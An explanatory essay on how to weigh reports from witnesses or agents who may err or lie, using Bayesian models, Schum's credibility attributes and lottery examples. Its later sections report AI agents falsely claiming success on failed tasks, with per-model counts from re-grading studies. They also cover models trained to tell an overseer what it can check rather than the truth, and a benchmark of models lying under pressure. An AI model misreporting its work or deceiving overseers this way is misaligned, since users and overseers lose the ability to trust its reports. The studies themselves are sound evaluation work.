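# Weighing reports from other agents that may be mistaken or deliberately misleading

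## From an event to a report: three places where errors enter

People, companies and software agents learn much of what they know about one another from reports, so they must decide how far to believe them. Two centuries ago Laplace, in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, asked how probable a lottery draw is once a witness has announced it, given the witness's truthfulness and, separately, his chance of not being mistaken. Lawyers, historians, intelligence analysts and engineers have since developed their own methods. In all these fields, a report can go wrong at several points on its way from the event, and the listener receives only the result.

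Suppose A tells you that B failed to deliver a shipment. B may have held the goods back on purpose, or sent the truck to the wrong depot by mistake. Or the shipment may have arrived, and A either looked in the wrong bay or knows it arrived and is lying. You would hear the same report in all four cases, though it is true only in the first two.

### The chain from intention to belief

B intends something and then acts. The result, here a delivery or the lack of one, is the event. A's senses pick up some trace of it, A forms a belief, and A gives a report. You read the report and form your own belief.

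An *action error* is a gap between what an agent intends and what it does. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, represent this gap in a formal language for robots. In their action advance(x, y), x is the distance the robot orders its motors to cover and y is the distance it actually covers. The robot chooses x but doesn't directly control y, so it may order 0.7 meters and travel 0.8. They model sensor noise separately. A reading of 3.1 meters to the wall should raise the robot's confidence that the wall is about that far away, but doesn't make it certain.

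A *perception error* arises between the event and A's belief, when A comes to believe something false about what happened without anyone lying. In *MITRA*, a general model of how software agents come to trust each other, Staab and Muller (2010) note that an agent's own observations go wrong only through faulty sensors, while messages from others can also be wrong because the sender is dishonest or incompetent.

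*Deception* comes one link later, between A's belief and A's report, when A chooses the report in order to give you a false belief. The report itself may be true. Staab and Muller include messages that are accurate but partial or out of context. For example, A could report that the bay was empty at nine o'clock and leave out that the truck came at ten. A false report is not deception if A makes it sincerely.

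A mistake and a lie can cancel out. Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* considers four hypotheses about a witness who announces that someone has drawn a white ball from an urn: he is honest and right, honest and mistaken, lying and right about what he saw, or lying and mistaken. In the last case, if the ball can only be white or black, his report is true because the lie reverses the mistake. A true report therefore doesn't prove that its source was honest or saw correctly.

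Errors can also enter in two smaller ways. A may make a slip while reporting, such as meaning to tick "delivered" but ticking the box below it. You may also draw the wrong conclusion from the report. Schum's *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence* (2005) describes intelligence analysts who drew a wrong conclusion from an excellent photograph because its label had been misdated by accident, and they thought the picture was two days old when it was two weeks old.

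### What makes a witness believable

David Schum, who studied evidence across law, psychology and probability, split a witness's credibility into three attributes. He took them from a definition of knowledge that goes back to Plato: you know that something happened if it did happen, you had good evidence for it, and you believed that evidence. The listener has only the testimony and must work through these conditions in reverse order.

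The first attribute is *veracity*, whether A believes what A told you. The second is *objectivity*, whether A formed that belief from what A's senses delivered rather than from what A expected or wished. The third is *observational sensitivity*, which depends on how good A's senses were and on the conditions at the time. If A has disliked B for years and glances into the bay expecting to find it empty, A may fail on objectivity even with perfect eyesight. Objectivity and observational sensitivity both concern errors of perception, but the remedies differ, since better lighting does little to correct an observer who sees what they expect.

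Philosophers have produced many counterexamples to that definition of knowledge. Schum knew them but found them unconvincing, and he used the definition as a heuristic. His better argument comes from a search of more than fifty treatises on the law of evidence, from which he collected 24 questions that lawyers use to attack or support a witness. Every question fitted under at least one of the three attributes. He counts sixteen that bear on exactly one attribute, four on two and three on all three, which adds up to 23 and leaves one question unaccounted for. The slide *Tests of testimonial credibility (Schum)* (1998) gives examples of such tests, including sensory defects, the duration of the observation, expectancies, stakes and motives, corruption, and self-contradiction.

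Questions that bear on more than one attribute are harder to classify. Suppose A told a colleague last week that B's shipment had arrived, but now reports that it hasn't. A may be lying now, but may also have sincerely changed their mind or be misremembering, because a witness's belief can change between observing and testifying. Schum accepted that this could be added to the chain as a further link.

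He kept *competence* separate from all this. A competent witness had access to the event and could understand it. If A works at the depot and knows what the shipment looks like, A is competent, but you have learned nothing about A's honesty. Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Believability of Evidence*, call it a basic error of intelligence analysis to treat a human source's competence as evidence of credibility. Tucker, in *From Unreliable Sources*, objects that understanding is not necessary. A mole might have a colleague pose as a double agent and pass the enemy true and valuable material that the colleague believes is disinformation. The objection is fair as applied to the colleague, but the mole understood the material very well, so the example better shows that the person who speaks to you may not be the source whose competence matters.

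| Link | What can go wrong | Attribute that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| B's intention to B's act | Action error by B | None: the attributes describe the witness |
| Event to A's senses | Perception error | Observational sensitivity; access |
| A's senses to A's belief | Perception error | Objectivity; understanding |
| A's belief to A's report | Deception, or a slip in reporting | Veracity |
| A's report to your belief | Your own perception error | Your own accuracy as a reader |

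The first row is a gap that matters here, because even a perfect witness can establish that the shipment never came without establishing whether B meant it.

### How far one report should move you

Bayes' rule gives the size of the step. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves your opinion unchanged, and a ratio below 1 means the report is evidence against the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, likelihood ratios are now a common measure of the relevance of evidence at trial.

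Suppose that in the example B fails on purpose 5% of the time, fails by accident another 5%, and delivers the other 90%. When B fails, A reports it 95% of the time. When B delivers, A wrongly reports a failure 8% of the time, 4% through misperception and 4% through lying. The likelihood ratio of A's report is 0.95 / 0.08, or about 11.9, so the report raises the odds of failure from 1:9 to about 1.3:1, a probability of 57%.

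That is less than most people would expect from a witness who catches 95% of real failures. It is this low because B usually delivers, which gives A many more chances to accuse B falsely than correctly. If B failed only 1% of the time, the same report from A, with the same error rates, would leave the probability of failure at 11%.

The four explanations divide as follows.

| Explanation | Prior × chance of the report | Product | Share after the report |
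|---|---|---|---|
| B failed on purpose | 0.05 × 0.95 | 0.0475 | 28% |
| B tried and slipped | 0.05 × 0.95 | 0.0475 | 28% |
| B delivered, A misperceived | 0.90 × 0.04 | 0.0360 | 22% |
| B delivered, A lied | 0.90 × 0.04 | 0.0360 | 22% |

Each share is its product divided by 0.167, the sum of all four products. The table ignores double faults of the kind Laplace described, and slips in reporting. A's report greatly changed the odds of failure versus delivery, but the odds of deliberate versus accidental failure stayed even, because A is equally likely to report either kind of failure and the likelihood ratio between them is therefore exactly 1.

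### Reasoning in stages

This kind of reasoning, with one or more uncertain steps between the evidence and the question, is called *cascaded inference*. Schum (1989), in *Knowledge, probability, and credibility*, treated the assessment of a witness as a cascade in its own right. The example can also be worked backwards along the chain. Given the report, the probability that A believes it is 78%, the total of everything in the table except the lie. If A believes it, the probability that B failed is 73%. If B failed, the probability that B meant to is 50%. Multiplying the three gives 28% again.

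A cascade can also run on past the event to something you care about more. Say you want to know whether B is a careless partner, who fails 40% of the time, or an ordinary one, who fails 10% of the time. A failure that you saw yourself would favor "careless" by 4 to 1. For a failure that you only heard about, Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, derived the likelihood ratio. Write h for the *hit rate*, the chance that A reports a real failure, and f for the *false-positive rate*, the chance that A reports a failure that did not occur. If neither depends on what sort of partner B is, their formula comes down to:

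likelihood ratio = [P(failure if careless) × (h − f) + f] / [P(failure if ordinary) × (h − f) + f]

With h = 0.95 and f = 0.08, A's errors reduce the ratio from 4 to 0.428 / 0.167, or about 2.6.

If failures are ten times rarer, 4% for a careless partner and 1% for an ordinary one, a failure you see yourself is still worth 4 to 1. But A's report is worth only 1.3 to 1, because A's false accusations now outnumber the true ones. The rarer the event, the more credible a witness you may need, which is why Schum and Martin insist on the two separate probabilities and not just their ratio.

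They also allow h and f to depend on the larger question, which makes the witness's conduct itself evidence about that question. If A invents failures only about partners A has quarreled with, an accusation is a sign of a quarrel even when the goods arrived on time.

A biased witness, in Schum and Martin's sense, prefers to give or avoid a certain report, and may do so without lying. Suppose C, a friend of B with poor eyesight, reports only 24% of B's real failures but falsely reports a failure only 2% of the time when B delivered. When C does report a failure, the likelihood ratio is 0.24 / 0.02, or 12, slightly higher than A's, because C's reluctance to accuse B makes up for the poor eyesight. This kind of bias changes the strength of a report, whereas a lack of veracity can change its direction. If a source reports failure more often when B delivered than when B failed, the ratio drops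 below 1 and an accusation becomes evidence that B delivered.

A second-hand report adds a stage to the cascade. Suppose D tells you that A reported a failure, and D relays A's reports exactly as accurately as A reports deliveries. The combined hit rate is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.08, about 0.91, and the combined false-positive rate is 0.08 × 0.95 + 0.92 × 0.08, about 0.15. The likelihood ratio falls from 11.9 to 6.1, and the probability that B failed falls from 57% to 40%, so failure is now less likely than not. D's false positives can also involve more than misquoting A. Secular Frontier's *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (2016), following Schum, explains that a listener who depends wholly on D must allow that A may have told D nothing, and perhaps never looked into the bay.

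The same article holds that testimony is only as credible as its weakest attribute. That is right as an upper limit, but a chain is usually less reliable than its weakest link. Tucker multiplies the reliabilities of the links, so a source who receives information with a reliability of 0.5 and passes it on with a reliability of 0.9 delivers it at 0.45. Reliability here means the share of the original information that survives. It differs from the chance that the report is true, since a pure guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. In the earlier example, the quantity to multiply is h − f, which is 0.87 for each link and 0.76 for the two together.

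### Why the cause matters

If you only want to know whether B failed, only the combined 8% for A's lies and mistakes matters, not the split between them. An old encyclopaedia's article on probability, in the volume *Phy–Pro*, distinguishes dishonest witnesses from mistaken ones, then sets the distinction aside because the overall probability that a witness's statement is true is "a true measure of the value of his evidence". This reasoning is correct when you are judging a single claim.

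It stops being enough once you have to deal with A and B again. Suppose you learn that A and B are bidding for the same contract, and you double A's rate of lying to 8%. The probability that B failed drops to 47%. If you learn instead that the lights in the depot were out, and you double A's rate of misperception, the probability also drops to 47%. But the probability that A lied to you is 35% in the first case and 18% in the second.

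Those two versions of A call for different treatment next time. Someone who misperceives in the dark will do it again in the dark, whatever is at stake, but will be as accurate as ever in daylight. Someone who lies to win a contract may be accurate about everything else. Tucker describes how an adversary can exploit this by sending analysts a stream of true, checkable and unimportant information, then slipping in one harmful falsehood. Past average accuracy is a reasonable forecast for an honest source with poor eyesight who keeps working in the same conditions, but it is close to useless for a liar who is waiting for the right moment. A record of right and wrong reports may not reveal which kind of source you have.

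Blame also depends on the cause. If you cut B off for bad faith on A's word alone, you will be right 28% of the time. Staab and Muller point out that an agent who does not know why a failure happened can mistake an excusable one for evidence of untrustworthiness, or the reverse. The right repair depends on the cause too. An address check helps if B slipped, and a lamp in the depot helps if A misperceived. Neither helps if A lied. In that case, you would want a receipt that A cannot alter, or a contract that A does not stand to win.

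## Why a record of right and wrong reports cannot by itself show lying

Suppose you have kept A's last thousand reports about B's deliveries and later learned the truth about every one. A was right 800 times. Even from a record this long, you can't determine whether the other 200 reports were lies, and a few lines of algebra show why.

### One number, two unknowns

Let e be the probability that A misperceives whether a shipment arrived, and d the probability that A then reports the opposite of what A believes. Assume for now that both are the same whether or not the shipment arrived, and that A is no more likely to lie after a mistake than after a correct look. A's report is right if A saw correctly and was honest, or if a lie reversed a mistake:

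P(right) = (1 − e)(1 − d) + ed = ½[1 + (1 − 2e)(1 − 2d)]

Laplace gave the middle expression in 1820. The one on the right is a rearrangement of it, and is more useful here because e and d appear only in the product (1 − 2e)(1 − 2d). Each factor is 1 if that kind of error never happens and 0 if it happens half the time, which makes the report no better than a coin toss.

A record of 80% fixes the product at 0.6. Many pairs of e and d have that product, including these:

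- e = 0.2 and d = 0: A is honest but sees badly.
- e = 0 and d = 0.2: A sees perfectly and lies one time in five.
- e = 0.1 and d = 0.125: A does some of each.

None of the first source's wrong reports are lies, while all of the second's and 56% of the third's are. Another thousand reports would give you a better estimate of the product but would not help you separate it into its factors. Dropping the assumption of equal rates and keeping separate records for shipments that came and shipments that didn't would not help either, because you would then have four unknowns to estimate from two measured error rates.

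The record doesn't show what A believed. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. A record of right and wrong reports measures only truthfulness. According to *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a study of the logic of lying, a listener must know that a claim is false and that the speaker believes it to recognize a mistake, and must know that the speaker knows the claim is false to recognize a lie. A listener who may be wrong about both the claim and the speaker's belief can only suspect a mistake or a lie.

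Other links in the chain add factors of the same form. If A ticks the wrong box with probability s, and you misread the form with probability m, all independently, then

P(right) = ½[1 + (1 − 2e)(1 − 2d)(1 − 2s)(1 − 2m)]

Laplace's formula for a fact passed along a chain of witnesses also has this form, with one factor for each witness, when the fact is as likely to be true as false. A fourth kind of source can therefore have a record of 80% without ever lying. It misperceives 10% of the time and ticks the wrong box 5% of the time, and you misread its forms 8.3% of the time, so some of the errors you count against it are yours.

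### What the record is still good for

You can still weigh the claim without knowing the cause. If B fails to deliver 10% of the time, an accusation from any of these sources raises the probability of failure to 31%.

This works only while conditions stay the same. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* gives an example of how badly it can fail when they change. A witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that number 79 was drawn from an urn of a thousand numbers. If he has no favorite number, the probability that he is telling the truth is 90%, because a lie could have named any of 999 numbers and so would rarely have named 79. But if he has bet on 79, and one in nine of his lies would now name it, the probability drops to 9/120, or 7.5%, even though he is as truthful overall as before.

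### What breaks the tie

To separate the factors in the product, you need a situation where you know one of them or have reason to think that only one has changed. The two most direct tests each isolate a different factor.

| Source | Ordinary record | In plain view (e = 0) | Nothing to gain by lying (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.2, d = 0 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| e = 0, d = 0.2 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
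| e = 0.1, d = 0.125 | 80% | 87.5% | 90% |

One test is to have A report on shipments that are close by and well lit, and to find out the truth by some other route. A single wrong report then rules out the honest source, apart from slips. The source that lies one time in five has a 1.2% chance of giving twenty right reports in a row, and the mixed source has a 7% chance. Telling these two sources apart by their rates of right reports, 80% and 87.5%, takes more than a hundred reports. A also mustn't suspect the test, since a liar who adapts to it will be honest about these shipments and lie about others.

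Even without such cunning, an agent that behaves well on questions you can check may not do so on those you can't. Friedl and colleagues consider an AI system that labels computer code as correct or incorrect, trained on feedback from an engineer whose judgments are always right on the training examples. One system could learn to give the correct label, and another to give the label the engineer would give. Both have perfect records on code the engineer judges correctly, but the second mislabels code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. They prove that whenever such code exists, a training method with no preference between equally capable systems may produce the second kind, though not that it will.

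**Different stakes.** If you change what A stands to gain, d should change and e should not. Political survey researchers have used this idea for years, because supporters of rival parties answer factual questions very differently and may not believe all their answers. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked Americans about future inflation around the 2024 presidential election and paid a random part of the sample for accuracy. The payments cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about 70%. That is far more than the typical share, which was about a quarter in Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 studies with 242 questions, summarized in PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*.

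Those percentages may not measure only the insincere part of the gap, because people who earn money for a correct answer may also think harder, which would change e as well. Many respondents have no settled belief and work out an answer on the spot, leaning toward whatever suits their party, which researchers call congenial inference. The review *Partisan Bias in Surveys* concludes that the gap is often not a sincere, considered difference of belief, but that it is hard to determine what else it is.

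Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, solved part of this problem with one extra question. Suppose a Democrat thinks her candidate has a 50% chance of winning, and a cash prize is worth one and a half times as much to her if the candidate wins. You pay her by a standard rule that gives more accurate forecasts a better chance of the prize. She does best by reporting 60%, because that raises her chance of getting the prize if her candidate wins, when she values it more, and lowers it if her candidate loses.

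She now chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, either she gets the prize and you donate to the candidate's campaign, or neither happens. In the second, either she gets the prize or you donate, but not both. Both tosses give even chances of the prize and of the donation, so they differ only in whether the two come together. She picks the first because the donation makes the candidate slightly more likely to win, and she values the prize more after a win. Picking the first toss shows that a person overstated the candidate's chances, picking the second shows that they understated them, and indifference shows that they reported their belief accurately.

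This method compares the report with what the person believes rather than with the truth, so an honest error can't be mistaken for a lie. But it depends on people choosing between lotteries as expected-utility theory predicts, and it shows the direction of the misreport but not its size. A misreport also isn't always deception in the full sense, since the Democrat may not care whether you believe her.

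Language models allow a cruder version, because we can ask the same model the same question twice. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK, a benchmark of over 1,500 examples that first elicits what a model believes and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure to lie. If the first answer is sincere, a mistaken belief does not explain why the second answer differs.

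A change of conditions is less informative when it could affect both factors. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs by AI agents doing customer-service tasks, such as changing flights or issuing refunds. The agents claimed success in 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. The agents may have made fewer false claims because the customer could catch them, or because a customer who saw that the phone still didn't work could tell them so, correcting an honest mistake. Advani, too, wants evidence from more settings of this kind before concluding that the checking caused the lower rate.

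**The direction of the errors.** Suppose ten of A's reports were wrong, and all ten helped A win a contract. If honest errors were equally likely to help or hurt, the chance of that would be 1 in 1,024. This is good evidence that A's interests had something to do with the errors, but weaker evidence of lying, since wishful perception leaves the same pattern. (A source that is wrong far more often than chance is a different matter, because it must have some information about the right answer.)

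**What the source could have known.** With software agents, a log often shows what information an agent had when it made a claim. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) has a rule for agents that report a database change as done when it failed. The report counts as a false claim if the agent never tried to make the change, but not if the agent could not yet have known about the failure. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, keep a more detailed log, which ties each fact to the item it describes. Reading the amount of one charge does not establish the amount of another, even if the two are equal. Lin and colleagues point out that such a log shows what information was available, not what the model relied on. An agent may have overlooked an error message that appears in its log.

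### Checking your own record

So far we have assumed that you know the truth about each delivery, but in practice you check A's reports against another record, which has its own errors. If that record is wrong 20% of the time, independently of A, a faultless source will appear to be right 80% of the time. If you never learn the truth, you have to estimate accuracy from how much several sources agree.

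The remedy is an independent re-check, but a re-check can share the faults of the original report. The National Basketball Association reviews its referees' decisions in the last two minutes of close games. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026) distinguishes the league's verdict on each decision from what the rules require. The league overturns a call only on clear and conclusive evidence, so it may grade some false calls as correct. Even if there were up to twice as many incorrect calls as the league lists, the estimated share of fouls that referees called would fall by only 0.01 to 0.02. Missed fouls are a bigger problem, because the league grades the referee's silence as correct when the video is inconclusive, and the data put no limit on how often this happens. Fouls that are hard to see on the court may also be hard to see on video, so the referee and the reviewer may miss the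 same ones.

Automated checks have the same weakness. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes mistakes in published rankings of AI agents. For example, one grading program did not run, one record included an action the agent never took, and one re-grade reconstructed the wrong test environment. All of these looked like ordinary results.

### Re-grading agents that claim success

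When an AI agent reports success on a task but the benchmark gives it a failing score, either the report or the score is wrong. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) tries to determine which by grading the saved work again.

They ran five agents once each on 108 professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. For 97 of the tasks, they could rerun the benchmark's grading program on the saved output without rerunning the agent. A pattern-matching program searched each agent's final message for a claim of success. If the message claimed success and the second grading reproduced a real failure, they confirmed the claim as false. If they couldn't repeat the grading, they left the claim unconfirmed. A language model then sorted the confirmed claims by severity, using the majority of three votes. Keeping the model out of the grading was sensible,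 because Advani had found that language models asked to spot false claims of success are easily swayed by an agent's confident wording.

In the results for the 97 tasks, a "hard" claim is one where the agent reported the work as verified despite a concrete defect, such as a missing file.

| Agent | Confirmed false claims | Of these, hard | Recorded passes that failed on re-grading | Recorded failures that passed on re-grading |
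|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 38 | 9 | 2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 35 | 31 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27 | 26 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 15 | 8 | 2 |

Re-grading turned only eight of the 215 recorded failures into passes, so a grading error can rarely explain why an agent claimed success but scored a failure. Errors in the agents' favor were much more common, as 36 of the 102 recorded passes failed on re-grading. Anyone who had compared the agents' claims with the original scores would have counted some false claims as true.

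On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, where agents use a computer's command line, Sediqin and colleagues re-graded public runs on 64 tasks. Sixteen recorded passes became failures, and no recorded failure became a pass. GPT-5.6 Sol had claimed success in 63% of the runs that failed on re-grading, and its successor GPT-6.1 Sol in 31%. For Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the figures were 47% and 25%, but the samples are so small that this difference could be due to chance. The researchers also checked every confirmed false claim on Terminal-Bench by hand and found that each one was false.

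Sediqin and colleagues ran the grading programs five times on the same output and got identical verdicts on all 108 tasks of the first benchmark. That rules out random variation, but a program with a faulty answer key would also return the same verdict five times. The second grading is good at catching a score that doesn't follow from the benchmark's own rules, but it can't catch a mistake in those rules.

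Sediqin and colleagues call the confirmed claims "lies" but define the word operationally, and they state that a false report does not show that the agent knew it was false. Re-grading removes much of the error in the listener's record but does not change e or d. Some of the false claims may have been honest errors, because the agents never saw the reference answers. In a subset of 50 tasks, 34 of the 61 hard false claims concerned work that had earned partial credit, and an agent that got much of a long task right may well have thought it had got everything right.

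The grading by severity doesn't help with this and may even mislead. In the claims that count as less serious, which are more than half of Sonnet's, the agent typically announced that all checks had passed although its own output already showed figures below the required level. With a hard claim, the agent may never have seen the defect, and to find out you would have to search the log for a failed test or an error message that came before the final report.

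## Judging a claim and the reliability of its source together

Often you have no record of a source's past reports to check. Suppose a stranger at the depot gate tells you that B failed to deliver. You don't know how often this person is right, and you may never find out whether B failed. You have only the report and your prior opinion of B, but you can use each to judge the other. The report should make you think it more likely that B failed. If you thought B was dependable, it should also make you trust the stranger less.

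In belief-based updating, you use what you already believe to judge both a claim and the reliability of its source (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019, *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*). In outcome-based updating, you compare a source's past reports with what turned out to be true. The paper's example of belief-based updating is someone who tells you that the Earth is flat. You become very slightly more inclined to believe it, and you trust that person less.

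### A source that either knows or guesses

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built the simplest model of revising your belief in a claim and your trust in its source together. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), the source is a scientific instrument that may or may not work, but the mathematics is the same for a witness. Either the source is perfectly reliable and always reports the truth, or it is a randomizer that says yes with probability *a* whatever the truth is. You don't know which kind you have. The model doesn't distinguish a randomizer that is ignorant from one that makes things up.

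Write h for the prior probability of the claim and r for the prior probability that the source is reliable. After one yes:

belief in the claim = h[r + a(1 − r)] / [hr + a(1 − r)]

trust in the source = hr / [hr + a(1 − r)]

Take the claim that B failed, with h = 10%, r = 50% and a = 0.5. A yes can come about in three ways:

- B failed and the source is reliable: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.
- B failed and the source guessed yes: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025.
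- B delivered and the source guessed yes: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225.

The total is 0.3. The claim is true in the first two cases, so belief rises to 0.075 / 0.3, or 25%. The source is reliable only in the first, so trust falls to 0.05 / 0.3, or 17%.

Suppose more strangers come along, each as likely as the first to be reliable, and none has spoken to the others. Each yes multiplies the odds of failure by 3.

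| Independent sources that have said yes | Belief that B failed | Trust in the first source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% |

Your trust in the first stranger recovers, even though they say nothing more, because the others have made the original report more plausible. In this example, your trust in the stranger is always two-thirds of your belief that B failed. The stranger must have been guessing if B delivered, and has a two-thirds chance of being reliable if B failed, since a guesser would also have been right half the time. Your trust therefore can't rise above 67%, even if you become certain that B failed.

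If the first stranger repeats the yes, and a randomizing source guesses afresh each time, belief rises only to 36%, compared with 50% when a second stranger agrees. But Bovens and Hartmann prove that two positive reports from one source raise the probability of a claim more than two from separate sources whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than one half. That happens when you trust the source little to begin with and a guesser would rarely say yes, because a second yes is then good evidence that the source isn't guessing. In one of their examples, where both a and r are 0.2, two positive readings raise the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 80% if they come from one instrument, and to 77% if they come from two.

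For a single report, a source with an even chance of being perfect or a coin-flipper is equivalent to an ordinary witness who is right three times in four, because both have a hit rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%. The two differ when they report more than once. If the stranger says yes, yes and then no, then under the model they must have been guessing all along, and belief goes back to 10%. The ordinary witness could easily give those same three answers, and the two yeses against one no would still leave belief above 10%.

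### How far an improbable report should lower trust

An improbable claim should lower trust in its source only if a randomizing source would be more likely than a reliable one to make it. A reliable source says yes whenever the claim is true, so with probability h, and a randomizing source says yes with probability a. A yes therefore multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by h / a. In the example this is 0.1 / 0.5, which turns even odds into 1 to 5. If h and a are equal, trust doesn't change, however improbable the claim.

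The standard example is a fair lottery with 100 tickets. A reliable witness has a 1% chance of naming ticket 1 as the winner, and so does a witness who picks a number at random. Hearing that ticket 1 won therefore doesn't help us judge whether the witness is reliable.

Philosophers have argued over this in debates about miracles. Robert Fogelin, defending David Hume's skepticism about miracles, wrote that we normally judge a report by how reliable the witness is, but that a sufficiently improbable report can make us doubt the witness. In his example, Henry tells story after story about meeting celebrities, and eventually it is so improbable that all of them are true that you stop believing any of them. Richard Price, who defended belief in miracles, had answered this kind of argument in 1767 by pointing out that we believe a newspaper that prints the winning number of a huge lottery, even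 though any given number is very unlikely to win.

In *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, McGrew analyzes the lottery with her own model, in which the uncertainty is about whether the witness speaks truly on this occasion, rather than whether the witness is perfect. Suppose the witness has a 75% chance of speaking truly and, when speaking falsely, is equally likely to name any of the 99 wrong numbers. When the witness names ticket 1, the probability that the witness is speaking truly stays at 75%, and the probability that ticket 1 won rises from 1% to 75%. The likelihood ratio is 0.75 / (0.25 / 99), or 297. It is large because, as with Laplace's witness to number 79, there are many possible false reports.

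A report can make its source less credible and still be strong evidence for what it says. Suppose a second witness, as reliable as the first and independent of the first, then names ticket 2. Before this report, ticket 1 had a probability of 75% and ticket 2 about 0.25%. Now both witnesses do lose credibility, as the probability that each spoke truly falls from 75% to 43%, with the remaining 14% spread over the other 98 tickets. But the report has also raised the probability of ticket 2 from about 0.25% to 43%.

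McGrew's explanation is that ticket 2 had become improbable *by type*, meaning less probable than the other things the witness might have said. A claim that is improbable only because it is specific doesn't make the witness less credible. If you say you met a neighbor called June walking a collie called Daisy, every detail is unlikely, but so are the details of any other walk. People will doubt you if you say Daisy was an elephant.

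The witness's incentives also matter, as they did when Laplace's witness had bet on his number. McGrew imagines a witness whose brother owns ticket 1 and has threatened her to make her announce it as the winner. She tells the truth about 75% of the time overall, but when another ticket has won and she speaks falsely, she names ticket 1 in 40% of cases. Tickets 1 and 2 were equally improbable winners before she spoke, but the probability that she is telling the truth drops to 8% if she announces ticket 1 and rises to 83% if she announces ticket 2.

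This also suggests a better explanation of why Henry loses credibility. People who invent stories put celebrities in them more often than truthful people meet celebrities. The improbability of his anecdotes taken together can't be the reason, because any long list of true anecdotes is also improbable as a whole.

Miracles are improbable as a type of event, so the lottery example doesn't fully answer Hume, and McGrew warns defenders of miracles against relying on it. But Fogelin's conclusion doesn't follow either, because further witnesses can restore a witness's lost credibility. If a third independent witness of the same quality also names ticket 2, the probability that it won, and that the second witness spoke truly, rises from 43% to 99.6%. Much of this increase depends on the setting. Two mistaken witnesses will rarely name the same wrong number out of 99, but they will often agree on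 a yes-or-no question, where a witness who is right 75% of the time only triples the odds. McGrew concedes that real cases are seldom as simple as lotteries, and that we often have only a vague idea of how many false stories a witness could have told.

She also objects to Bovens and Hartmann's model because real witnesses are almost never perfect, and imperfect ones rarely answer at random, since even a liar's answers depend on the truth. Everything else about an imperfect witness, including eyesight, honesty and the number of possible answers, has to go into the single number a, and the model has no way to revise it. This is a serious limitation if you want to know what is wrong with a source. It matters less if you only need the effect of a few yes-or-no reports from strangers, because you would know too little about them to fill in a richer model.

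### Do people's ratings fall and recover?

In *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (2018), Jens Koed Madsen, Ulrike Hahn and Toby Pilditch looked for this pattern in people. They asked 100 participants to estimate how likely the British stock market was to crash within six months, and how reliable economists are. Participants then read that one economist was completely certain of a crash, followed by a second and a third who agreed. After each report, they again estimated the likelihood of a crash and rated the reliability of every economist who had spoken so far. For comparison, they did the same with biologists who predicted that Norway's salmon population would grow, which most people already expected.

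On average, participants gave the crash a 29% chance beforehand and rated their trust in economists at 64%. After the first report, belief in the crash rose and trust in the economist fell. As the other economists agreed, trust in the first recovered, and the final averages were 65% for the crash and 62% for the economist. Trust in the biologist rose only from 73% to 78% over the three reports, a change that could be due to chance. The biologists expressed the same complete certainty as the economists, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain the initial drop in trust in the economist.

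The researchers repeated this in two further experiments with 100 people each, which they report in Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*. They measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which here are likelihood ratios for a change in ratings against no change. For the initial fall in trust, the factor was about 10,900 in one experiment and 353 in the other. For the recovery it was more than 100 billion and about 73,000. By the end, participants rated the first economist about as highly as the third, so they had gone back and revised their opinion of someone who had said nothing new. (When they learned that the experts had all trained at the same school, belief and trust generally fell again.)

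These results support the direction of each change but not its size. The researchers did not measure a, how often people thought an unreliable expert would predict a crash. With a = 0.5 and the averages from the 2018 experiment, the formulas imply that three reports should have raised belief in the crash to 97% and trust in the first economist to 76%. Both changed much less than that, perhaps because participants suspected from the start that economists get their ideas from one another. The text also told participants that the historical chance of a crash was 5%, but they took this prior less seriously than the researchers intended.

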